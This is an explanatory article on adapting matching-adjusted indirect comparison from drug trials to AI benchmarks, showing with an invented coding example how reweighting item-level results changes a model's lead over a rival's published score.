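# Comparing an AI model with a rival's published benchmark score by reweighting item-level results

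## Two models scored on different questions

Matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) is a statistical method for comparing two treatments that have not been tested side by side. It comes from drug assessment, where an analyst often has detailed patient records from one trial but only a published summary of another. An AI developer can be in a similar position. It knows how its own model did on every question of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what models can do. But it may know only a competitor's overall score on different questions and a short description of those questions. The developer could adapt MAIC to make the comparison fairer by weighting its own questions so that the set as a whole resembles the competitor's, then recalculating its model's score.

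In this invented example, a developer runs its model (the own model) on 1,000 coding tasks, 700 short and 300 long. The model solves 630 of the short tasks and 150 of the long ones, for a total of 780, or 78%. A competitor reports that its model (the rival model) scored 62% on 500 other coding tasks, 40% of them short and 60% long. The own model's headline score is 16 points higher.

The developer's model was tested on an easier set of tasks than the rival model. It solves 90% of short tasks but only 50% of long ones, and its set was 70% short and 30% long, while the rival's was 40% short and 60% long. To match the rival's mix, each short task in the developer's set counts as 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 of a task, and each long task counts as 0.6/0.3 = 2 tasks.

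| Invented example | Own tasks | Solved | Weight per task | Tasks after weighting | Solved after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 700 | 630 | 0.57 | 400 | 360 |
| Long | 300 | 150 | 2 | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | | 1,000 | 660 |

The new score is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, or 660 out of 1,000. The lead over the rival model falls from 16 points to 4, so three quarters of the original gap came from the mix of tasks.

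The 66% is an estimate of what one's own model would score on a set with the competitor's mix of short and long tasks. It is a good estimate only if short tasks are about equally hard in both sets and long tasks are too, which the calculation does not check.

The developer has to adjust its own model's score, for which it has detailed records, because nobody outside the competitor can break the rival's 62% down by task length. A model that solves 80% of short tasks and 50% of long ones would score 62% on the competitor's set, and so would a model that solves 65% and 60%. On the developer's own mix, the first would score 71% and the second 63.5%, and the published figures fit both equally well.

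### Items, characteristics and profiles

The parts of this example have names. An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, with its own scored result. Here each coding task is an item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits the making of a benchmark score into three steps: select the items, score the model on each one, and combine the item scores into a single figure. The ordinary accuracy figure uses every item, scores each as 1 or 0, and takes the plain mean. MAIC mostly leaves the first two steps alone and changes the third, putting a *weighted average* in place of the plain one:

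weighted score = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here y is an item's result (1 if the model solved it, 0 if not) and w is the item's weight. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the ordinary score. In the invented example, the 700 short items share one weight and the 300 long items share another, so the whole calculation fits in a two-row table.

*Item-level results* are the record of those ones and zeros, item by item. Anyone who runs a benchmark produces them, but they rarely become public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, says that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the overall score. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive started to show that this practice could change. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The archive doesn't help a developer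 whose competitor has published only a single percentage on a private set of tasks.

Alongside the percentage, the competitor may publish a summary of the items behind the score, called a *published profile*. In the invented example, the profile is a single line giving 40% short items and 60% long ones. Each property that a profile summarises, such as length, subject, language or the time a person needs for the task, is an *item characteristic*, which statisticians call a covariate. MAIC can use a characteristic only if each of the developer's own items is labelled with it and the competitor's profile gives its total or average.

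A difference in mix affects the score only if one's own model performs better on some kinds of item than on others. If it had solved 78% of both the short and the long tasks, reweighting by length would have left its score at 78%. Real benchmarks seem to vary a good deal in this respect. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance was spread across the subdomains of 19 language-model benchmarks, using five families of models. Pruning overrepresented subdomains shifted the overall scores substantially where performance had been uneven, but left them comparatively stable where it had been even. So when two item sets differ in mix, only a breakdown of the model's results can show whether the difference matters for that model.

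### Why the weights are odds

In the invented example, the weights can be calculated just by dividing one share by another. Statisticians usually describe the same weights as odds. This description still works with many characteristics, when there are too many combinations to divide by hand and the weights have to come from a formula.

Suppose the developer's 1,000 tasks and the competitor's 500 are pooled. The pool contains 900 short tasks, 700 from the developer and 200 from the competitor, so the odds that a randomly drawn short task came from the competitor are 200 to 700, or about 0.29. The other 600 tasks are long, with 300 from each side, so the odds for a long task are even, or 1.

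These odds are the number of the competitor's tasks that each of the developer's tasks stands in for. The competitor's set has two short tasks for every seven in the developer's, so each of the developer's short tasks counts as two sevenths of a task. Each long task counts as one. With these weights, the developer's 1,000 tasks count as 200 short and 300 long, the same numbers as in the competitor's set of 500.

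The hand calculation used weights of 0.57 and 2, while this one uses 0.29 and 1. The hand calculation's weights are twice as large because the developer's set is twice the size of the competitor's. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average, so the score is 66% either way. Only the ratio between the weights affects the score, and in both versions a long task weighs 3.5 times as much as a short one.

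Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2017), in *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal*, define the weight in the same way for drug trials, as a patient's odds of being in the competitor's trial rather than the company's own. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) describes the weight as proportional to the inverse of the odds of being in the company's own study. The two descriptions are equivalent, because odds of 2 to 7 for one trial are odds of 7 to 2 for the other. The second gives the method its name, "inverse-odds weighting".

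The glossary in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 18* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2016) can mislead readers who learn the method from it. It describes MAIC as weighting people by the inverse of their *propensity score*, the probability that someone with their characteristics ends up in a trial. Taken literally, and if the trial is the company's own, this describes a different calculation. In the invented example, a short task has a 700 in 900 chance of being the developer's, so its weight would be 900/700 = 1.29, and a long task's would be 600/300 = 2. Those weights give the developer's set the mix of both sets combined, 60% short and 40% long, and the score comes out at 74%. Matching the competitor's mix requires weights based on the odds instead.

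### Where the method comes from

Reweighting one group to look like another is a much older idea than MAIC. Someone comparing death rates in a seaside town full of pensioners and a young university town would first adjust them to the same mix of ages, which statisticians call standardisation. Phillippo and colleagues explain in their technical document that MAIC was new because it applied such methods when detailed records exist for only one of the groups.

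That situation is common in drug assessment. A company that wants a health service to pay for its new drug may have to show how the drug compares with one already in use, and often no trial has compared the two directly. The company has the records of every patient in its own trial, but only the published summary of the competitor's, typically average results and patient characteristics such as mean age and the share who are women. Having patient records from every relevant study is very rare, according to *Population-adjusted indirect comparisons*, a textbook chapter by Phillippo, Jansen and colleagues.

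In 2010 a team from the consulting firm Analysis Group and from Abbott Laboratories, the maker of adalimumab, proposed MAIC as a way to use all the data available in this setting. They tried it on two competing drugs for psoriasis, a skin disease. They had individual records for 1,025 patients from placebo-controlled trials of adalimumab, and the published averages from a placebo-controlled trial of etanercept with 330 patients. The adalimumab patients were younger on average than those in the etanercept trial, more of them had psoriatic arthritis, fewer had already tried systemic drugs or light therapy, and the disease covered less of their skin.

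The team weighted the adalimumab patients so that these averages, and all the others both sides had reported, were close to those of the etanercept trial. They then compared results at week 12 on a standard score of symptom severity. The share of patients whose symptoms had improved by at least 75% was 17.2 percentage points higher on adalimumab, and the share with an improvement of at least 90% was 14.8 points higher.

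Abbott, the maker of adalimumab, funded this study, and the authors worked for Abbott or for the consulting firm it had paid. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but an interested party produced the first MAIC. Interested parties will usually produce comparisons of AI models too, because whoever has the item-level results normally has a model to sell. The authors concluded that matching had kept differences in average patient characteristics from biasing the comparison, but this assurance covers only the characteristics that both sides recorded.

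MAIC has spread widely since then. *Assessing the Impact of Covariate Distribution and Positivity Violation* (2025), a simulation study, calls it the most widely used method of its kind and notes that companies increasingly rely on trials with no comparison group. A more recent application is *Matching-adjusted indirect comparisons of PARP inhibitor combinations in metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*, which compares one combination of cancer drugs with two competing combinations from separate trials. The researchers had patient records from one of the three trials. For each competitor, they removed the patients whom its trial would not have admitted, then computed the weights. A developer could likewise remove coding tasks of a kind that the competitor's benchmark excludes.

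### From patients to items

The drug setting carries over to benchmarks piece by piece:

| Drug assessment | AI evaluation | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Item | One coding task |
| Treatment | Model | The own model or the rival model |
| Trial | One model's run on a benchmark | 1,000 tasks or 500 tasks |
| Patient's outcome | Item's result | Solved or not solved |
| Patient characteristic, such as age | Item characteristic | Short or long |
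| Individual patient records | Item-level results | Results on each of the 1,000 tasks |
| Published averages of the other trial | Published score and profile | 62%, on 40% short and 60% long tasks |

Comparing AI models is easier than comparing drugs in one way, because a model can answer every item and any number of models can attempt the same item. A patient usually gets one treatment, and no one can then observe how the same patient would have done on the other drug, so an indirect comparison of two drugs may be the best that anyone can do for years. Someone could obtain the results missing from the invented example (the developer's model on the competitor's tasks, and the rival model on the developer's tasks) by running a test that might take an afternoon. They are missing because a company keeps its tasks or its model to itself, or because no one has paid for the run.

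Nobody seems to have applied MAIC to benchmarks of general-purpose AI models yet, so this use is still a proposal. Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the open web in early December 2026 found no published examples, although statisticians have used related weighting on clinical prediction models. The evidence on how well MAIC works comes mostly from medicine.

The nearest work on AI uses overall benchmark scores instead of item-level results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the scores of many models on many benchmarks and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. It uses overall scores because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback the paper notes is that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would in effect double its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) builds on this approach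 and adds a weight for each benchmark, based on its description.

This kind of linking needs benchmarks that have models in common. The invented example has only two scores, each from a benchmark that the other model was not tested on, so linking cannot distinguish a strong model on hard tasks from a weak model on easy ones. MAIC can do more with the same two scores because the developer can examine the items in one of the benchmarks.

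## Deciding whether an indirect comparison is needed

MAIC estimates the result of a test that nobody has run, so a developer should first find out whether someone can run it. The options, in order, are:

1. If the rival's items are public, run the own model on them.
2. If outsiders can use the rival model, run it on the own items.
3. If the competitor reports scores by category, compare the two models category by category.
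4. If none of these is possible, or a direct test would cost too much, consider MAIC.

With the first two options, both models answer the same items, so differences between item sets can't distort the result. The other two options require assuming that items recorded as the same kind are about equally hard in both sets.

### Public items

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes scores on many public benchmarks. A competitor can run its own model on the same tasks, so it doesn't need to reweight its results.

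Sometimes, though, a developer scores only part of a public benchmark, and how a competitor should compare its own model then depends on how the developer chose that part. Anthropic left out 16 of the 1,251 tasks in Legal Agent Benchmark because of defects in the data. It doesn't list them, but they are only 1.3% of the set, so running all 1,251 changes a competitor's score by at most 1.3 points. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks. Leaving out 17% of the set could change the score far more. But Anthropic says it dropped the tasks where the original program itself scored below 0.9 on the benchmark's tests, and a competitor can apply the same rule.

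A random subset is less of a problem. On BenchCAD, which asks models to write code for mechanical parts, Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files and compared its scores with OpenAI's on the full set. A random sample that large has about the same mix of parts as the full set, so the comparison needs no reweighting.

A direct comparison can be possible even when the items are private, if an independent organisation holds them. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, tests models from different companies on a partly private set of puzzles. Anthropic's card gives scores on the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark of 90% for Fable 5.1 and 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer whose competitor cites a benchmark like this should ask the organisation to test the developer's model too.

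### An available rival model

A developer can also keep its items private and run the competitor's model on them. Anthropic did this with its organic chemistry questions, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.2%.

This option depends on access, and sometimes the developer only has to wait. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was first available to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Other restrictions last longer. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, have to apply and show that they will use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*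 (Anthropic, 2026).

Testing Fable in place of Mythos can give a different answer, even though they share an underlying model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That 5-point difference is larger than the adjusted lead in the invented example.

Some outsiders get early access. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 through an API under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. It recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. A competitor is unlikely to get such an agreement, but an independent evaluator might, and could then run the missing test.

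Even when anyone can use the model, a different model may answer some of the questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer queries to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics. Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions, but a benchmark can contain far more questions on those topics than ordinary use does. When Anthropic later ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench with teams of agents, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, though under 1% of all turns. A tester should therefore check the logs to see which model answered each item.

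The other problem is confidentiality. Anyone using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts for this reason. A developer may be even less willing to give its private test questions to a direct competitor.

### When a direct test costs too much

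Cost is a weaker reason to avoid a direct comparison than it may seem. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.69 per task at its highest effort setting. At that price, one run on the 1,000 coding tasks in the invented example would cost about $5,700, which most AI developers can afford.

Some benchmarks for agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, are much more expensive to run. FrontierSWE v2 has only 34 engineering and research tasks, but each model attempts every task five times, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours per attempt. That can add up to 3,400 hours of work for a single model.

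A developer that cannot pay for a full run can test its model on a random sample of the rival's items. If the model scored about 66% on 100 of the 500 items, the margin of error would be roughly 9 points either way. That is wide, but it comes only from chance, so running more items would narrow it. MAIC can also have error from a hidden difference in difficulty between the two sets of items, which more items would not reduce.

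Choosing items carefully can make a small sample more informative. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 items. From a new model's results on 16 well-chosen items, they could predict its scores on 112 other groups of items with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Favouring items that required less text processing let them reach this accuracy with 85% less text processed in total.

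This method is of limited help here. It needs results from many other models on the same pool of items, which a developer won't have for a competitor's private set. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An error of 7 points would exceed the 4-point lead in the invented example, so a sample like this is better for finding large differences than for ranking models with close scores.

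### Scores by category

If no direct test is possible, the next best option is a breakdown of the rival's score by task type. Suppose the rival in the invented example had reported 80% on short tasks and 50% on long ones. The in-house model scored 90% and 50%, so it would lead by 10 points on short tasks and tie on long ones. If the rival had instead reported 65% and 60%, the in-house model would lead by 25 points on short tasks and trail by 10 on long ones.

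Both breakdowns fit the published 62%, so MAIC gives a 4-point lead in either case. The category scores are more useful because they show which breakdown is true, which a customer with mostly long tasks would want to know. They also let readers weight the categories to suit their own needs.

Breakdowns in system cards can be just as informative. On BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems, Anthropic separates the problems that human experts could solve from those they could not. Mythos 5.1 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on the first group and by 15.3 points on the second. An overall lead would not show this difference and would depend on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contained.

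A category comparison still needs the number of items in each category, since a score based on 20 items can easily be off by 20 points. It also adjusts only for the categories reported. If the rival's long tasks are in harder programming languages, comparing long tasks with long tasks won't correct for that.

### What developers disclose about private items

MAIC is the best remaining option when the items are private, the rival model is unavailable and its developer has published no useful breakdown. Anthropic's organic chemistry questions come close to meeting these conditions for a developer that wants to compare its own model with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic has not released the questions and only vetted users can run Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic has not published a profile of the questions that MAIC could use. It names several kinds of task, such as predicting reaction products and planning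 how to make a molecule, but doesn't give the number of questions or the share of each kind.

Other private evaluations have similar gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "Production Benchmarks", which are conversations resembling difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are harder than a list of their topics would suggest.

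| Evaluation | Access to items | Number of items given | Information about the mix | Enough for MAIC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (Anthropic's card) | Public | 1,235 of 1,251 | Anyone can label the public tasks | Yes, but a direct test is possible |
| ProgramBench (Anthropic's card) | Public | 166 of 200 | Anyone can label the public tasks | Yes, but a direct test is possible |
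| SpatialBench Verified (Anthropic's card) | Private | 115 | General description, no shares | No |
| AutomationBench (Anthropic's card) | Private test set | None | Six business areas, no shares | No |
| Organic chemistry (Anthropic's card) | Private | None | Kinds of task, no shares | No |
| Production Benchmarks (OpenAI's card) | Private | None in the description | Safety categories, no shares in the description | No |

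A list of categories without their shares is not enough for reweighting. If the competitor in the invented example had said only that its set contained short and long tasks, the adjusted score of one's own model could be anywhere from 50%, if nearly all the tasks were long, to 90%, if nearly all were short.

The evaluations for which MAIC would be most useful tend to lack a profile. MAIC may currently be most practical for public benchmarks that are too expensive to run, because the developer can label the tasks itself and build as detailed a profile as it likes, without depending on the competitor's summary.

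### The case for releasing item-level results

Developers could make most of these workarounds unnecessary by publishing item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the paper that introduced the OpenEval archive, argues that they should release these alongside overall scores whenever this is legal and ethical. For each item, the release would include the question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score.

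The paper's main reason is that overall scores can hide faults in a benchmark. One of its examples is a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animals are afraid of which. When the researchers grouped the questions by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". The models' scores therefore seemed to depend partly on which animals they tended to name, not just on their skill at deduction.

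OpenEval's responses come from existing collections of results and from new runs, and each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models. The archive is most useful to a developer if it already contains the rival model's results on a public benchmark, because the developer then has to run only its own model.

The most obvious objection to releasing test items is *contamination*, which occurs when the items end up in a model's training data and can inflate its score. Some researchers have proposed encrypting test data or restricting access to it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replied in *Position*, an earlier version of the same paper, that secrecy would widen the gap between companies that own private data and everyone else. The current version still argues that openness helps outsiders detect contamination, but it now accepts that developers could hold some items back, give access only to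 verified users or delay publication.

According to the paper, developers would have to convert and check the files, but would not need to run their models again. Maintaining a shared archive would take continuing effort from many groups.

The paper allows for licensing restrictions but gives less attention to confidentiality, which may be the harder objection to answer. Some test items resemble private conversations with users, others belong to another company, and a developer may not want to reveal which abilities it is working on.

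However, a fair comparison requires much less than a full release. A competitor could publish a table that lists each item's length, subject and result but omits the question and response. This would give models nothing to memorise and would let others compare scores for any combination of the listed characteristics. Even a count of items in each category would be enough for a basic MAIC.

### What to have in hand

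Before starting a MAIC, the developer needs:

- **Own item-level results**, with every item labelled for the characteristics in the rival's profile.
- **The rival's score**, and how the competitor calculated it, for example as an average over five attempts.
- **The number of rival items** behind that score, after any exclusions.
- **A profile of those same items**, with shares or averages. A profile of the whole benchmark may be misleading if the competitor scored only a selected part.
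- **The test settings for both models**, such as the tools and time allowed, because these can change a model's score even on identical items.

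## Choosing the item characteristics to match

In the invented example, the developer matches only one item characteristic, whether a task is short or long. A real comparison usually needs several. When no reference model links the two item sets, the rule is to match every characteristic that differs between the sets and affects how likely the developer's model is to succeed. This rule adapts advice from Phillippo and colleagues, who recommend adjusting for everything that influences patients' results when comparing drugs without a common comparator. When a reference model does link the sets, it is enough to match fewer characteristics.

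The rule applies only to the developer's own model. The rival model's 62% was already measured on the rival items, so the developer doesn't need to know what makes a task hard for the rival model.

A characteristic with the same average in both sets may still need matching, because weighting by another characteristic can change that average. Suppose half the tasks in each of the invented sets are in Python, but in the developer's set Python accounts for 420 of the 700 short tasks and only 80 of the 300 long ones. Giving long tasks more weight cuts Python's share from 50% to 40%. If the model is better at Python than at other languages, its adjusted score will be too low. The simplest safeguard is to match on programming language as well.

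### Too few characteristics or too many

Leaving out a characteristic that matters biases the result. Including one that has no effect on success doesn't change the expected score, but it makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose the developer also matched the year each task was written, and the year had nothing to do with length or success. In the developer's set, 90% of tasks date from 2025 and 10% from 2026, while the competitor's set is split evenly. Each 2026 task would then count nine times as much as a 2025 task of the same length. The expected score is still 66%, but a tenth of the tasks now carry half the weight. The margin of error grows from about ±3.5 points to about ±6, as if the developer had 250 equally weighted tasks instead of 700.

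When in doubt, it is therefore safer to include a characteristic, as long as the item set is large enough. Five yes-or-no characteristics already divide the items into 32 kinds, and the developer may have only a few items of some kinds.

### Fixing the list before seeing the scores

The developer could find out which characteristics matter by breaking down its own model's results. But this also makes it easy to rig the comparison. Ten candidate characteristics allow 1,024 different lists, many of which will give different adjusted scores. A developer could calculate them all and publish the one that gives its model the largest lead, without making any arithmetic errors. Phillippo and colleagues warned that MAIC gives analysts "very considerable leeway" to pick and choose. They point to guidelines that require analysts to name the relevant characteristics in advance and support them with published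 evidence or expert opinion.

A developer can follow the same practice by publishing its list before it runs its model on the items. If it has already run the model, it can ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to choose the characteristics, based on research or on results from other models. It should also write the list before checking what the rival's profile contains. If the profile lacks a listed characteristic, the developer can then report that it could not match it, instead of quietly dropping it.

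### Subject, format, length and language

An item's subject is easy to record and captures differences in what a model knows, but not how demanding the item is. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on a method for rating test items, the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others.

Format matters partly because of guessing. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% on questions with four options and 64% on questions with ten. But the number of options doesn't show how many are plausible. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of thousands of models to estimate how hard questions were, then had a language model propose explanations and tested these on other questions. In a set of logic puzzles, questions with many plausible options were noticeably harder than the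 rest.

Most of the explanations that the evidence supported concerned the steps needed to reach an answer, such as keeping track of intermediate results, rather than the length of the text. To test whether these features cause difficulty, the researchers edited questions, for example by adding a fourth kind of clothing to a sum about three. Edits meant to make questions harder lowered average accuracy by 15 percentage points on school maths problems and by 24 on the logic puzzles.

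The length of a coding task's description is also a poor predictor of its difficulty. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict which of 45,769 tasks one coding agent would solve. They reported *AUC*, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A predictor using only the length and wording of the description scored 0.60. Adding features of the reference solution and the code repository raised this to 0.86, and the best predictors were the number of lines to delete, the number of separate edits and the distance between them.

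The 0.86 may be somewhat too high. The researchers split the tasks at random, so the predictor had probably been trained on other tasks from the same repositories and could partly recognise them. Still, the size of the reference solution looks like a useful characteristic to match, and a competitor could publish the average size without revealing any tasks.

Length matters when one item contains several problems. A model that gets each of ten additions right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time.

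Matching items by language, whether human or programming, helps account for gaps in a model's training. But the label "Swahili" could mean questions written in Swahili or translated from English, and these may not be equally hard.

### The time a person needs

Human completion time is one of the better single measures of difficulty for long tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulty from models' results and compared it with the time people needed. On 170 tasks from METR, estimated difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit).

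In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. A 5-hour task is therefore much harder for AI than a 30-minute task, while a 30-minute task is only slightly harder than a 3-minute one. Two sets of tasks with the same average time can contain very different shares of hard tasks, which is a reason to match the share of tasks in several time bands instead of the average time.

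The time a task takes people also doesn't reflect difficulties that only AI models have. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, 76% of the tasks that take a skilled user over two hours were hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of those that take under 30 minutes, because agents struggled to read the screen and operate the software.

Another problem is that only a small set of benchmarks reports human time directly, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents. The reported times can also be rough. METR typically has about four people attempt each task and averages the successful attempts, but for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's estimate instead.

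### Ratings by people and by models

Experts can rate items as easy, medium or hard, which is cheaper than timing people. But the items that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Cui and colleagues report that on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, human annotators agreed with the difficulty estimated from models' answers on only 73% of pairs of questions, where chance would give 50%. Difficulty is unusually hard to judge on WinoGrande, and ratings may be more accurate on other benchmarks.

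A more detailed approach is to rate what each item demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and volume of work. A nineteenth measure records how hard an item is to guess. They used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They then trained a predictor of success for each of 15 models, using only these ratings.

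The average AUC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on held-out tasks and 0.75 on held-out benchmarks. For o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The result for held-out benchmarks is the most relevant to MAIC, which carries results from one benchmark to another.

The study also found that predicted success rates on unfamiliar benchmarks differed from actual ones by 3.7 percentage points on average, almost as much as the 4-point lead in the invented example. The calculation groups items by their predicted chance of success, so the error for a single benchmark could be larger.

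Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, found a similar drop for coding agents. They combined a language model's ratings of each task with a numerical summary of the task's text and reference solution. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84 on new tasks from four familiar benchmarks, while their methods had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.74 on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

These figures make the ratings look better than they are, because they pool many agents. Each agent's average performance alone already gave an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73 on the familiar benchmarks and 0.57 to 0.64 on the unfamiliar ones. When the predictor could also use agents' actual results on the tasks, the AUC rose above 0.9, so the ratings evidently leave out much of what makes a coding task hard.

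Even so, rated demands may be the best option for private benchmarks. The scales of Zhou and colleagues are public, so a competitor could use a language model to rate its private items on them and then publish only the average ratings. The developer could rate its own items with the same scales and model.

### Difficulty estimated from other models' answers

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed it for exams. A common version is:

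probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 27% for a model one unit below. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) also describes a guessing parameter, which can account for the chance of picking the right option at random.

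This measure has the advantage of reflecting which items are hard for AI models, even when nobody can say why. Evaluators don't need thousands of models to calculate it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to estimate item difficulties on three benchmarks from the answers of 22 models.

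A single difficulty figure may not show which kind of ability an item needs. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the US research institute Ai2, extends item response theory to several abilities at once. Ai2 used the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, with over 34,000 questions, and did not label the benchmarks by purpose for the program. Two main abilities emerged, general reasoning and safety.

The abilities that the benchmarks measured did not always match their usual labels. BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that researchers often class as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A developer that matched only the share of "safety" questions could therefore be treating questions that need different abilities as equivalent.

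BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% when assuming that each model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. But BenchMIRT had other models' answers to the same questions, so this result is little evidence of how well it would predict answers to questions that no model has tried. The study also covers only models released by March 2025, and a different choice of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

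For MAIC, the main problem with matching on item difficulty is that the difficulty scale has no natural zero. If each developer sets the average difficulty of its own items to zero, an easy benchmark and a hard one will have the same average, and matching the averages will change nothing. One way to get a common scale is to run some of the same models on both sets of items. But any of those models could then serve as a reference model, and item response theory could compare the developer's model with the rival's directly. Estimated difficulties are also noisy, which leaves some bias even after matching.

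### Making sure both sides mean the same thing

Matching works only if both sides define a characteristic in the same way. They may, for example, define "long task" differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that length can refer to steps, tool uses, amount of text or elapsed time, and that no single number of steps makes a task long.

Even benchmarks that all use human time can be hard to reconcile. *OSWorld 2.0* divides its tasks at 30 minutes and 2 hours, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, divides its problems at 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. They have no boundary in common, so nobody can convert the shares of tasks in one benchmark's time bands into shares for the other's. Cybench, a set of security challenges, records how long the first human solver took, which is probably much less time than a typical expert would need.

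In the invented example, suppose the developer calls a task long if a person needs over 2 hours, but the competitor hasn't said what it means by the 60% of its tasks that are long. Suppose also that 200 of the developer's 700 short tasks take between 30 minutes and 2 hours, and that its model solves 140 of them. Of its 300 long tasks, 100 take over 4 hours, and the model solves 30 of those. The adjusted score then depends on the competitor's definition:

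| Competitor's definition of "long" (invented) | Own tasks that fit it | Solved, short tasks | Solved, long tasks | Adjusted score | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | 500 | 98% | 58% | 74% | 12 points |
| Over 2 hours | 300 | 90% | 50% | 66% | 4 points |
| Over 4 hours | 100 | 83% | 30% | 51% | −11 points |

Each row uses the same results and the same published profile. The developer can relabel its own tasks using any definition based on human time, so it only needs to know which definition the competitor used. If the competitor won't say, the developer should publish the whole range of reweighted scores.

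Relabelling doesn't help if "long" means the rival model took more than, say, 50 steps. The developer can't know how many steps the rival model would take on the developer's tasks, and counting its own model's steps would measure something else. The number of steps also depends partly on whether the model is succeeding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. Matching on steps would therefore mean matching partly on the result the comparison is supposed to estimate, so a usable characteristic has to describe the item as it was before any model attempted it.

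## Computing the weights

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the developer can compute each weight by dividing the competitor's share of that kind of item by its own share. This usually doesn't work for two or more characteristics, because published profiles tend to give a total for each characteristic but not for their combinations.

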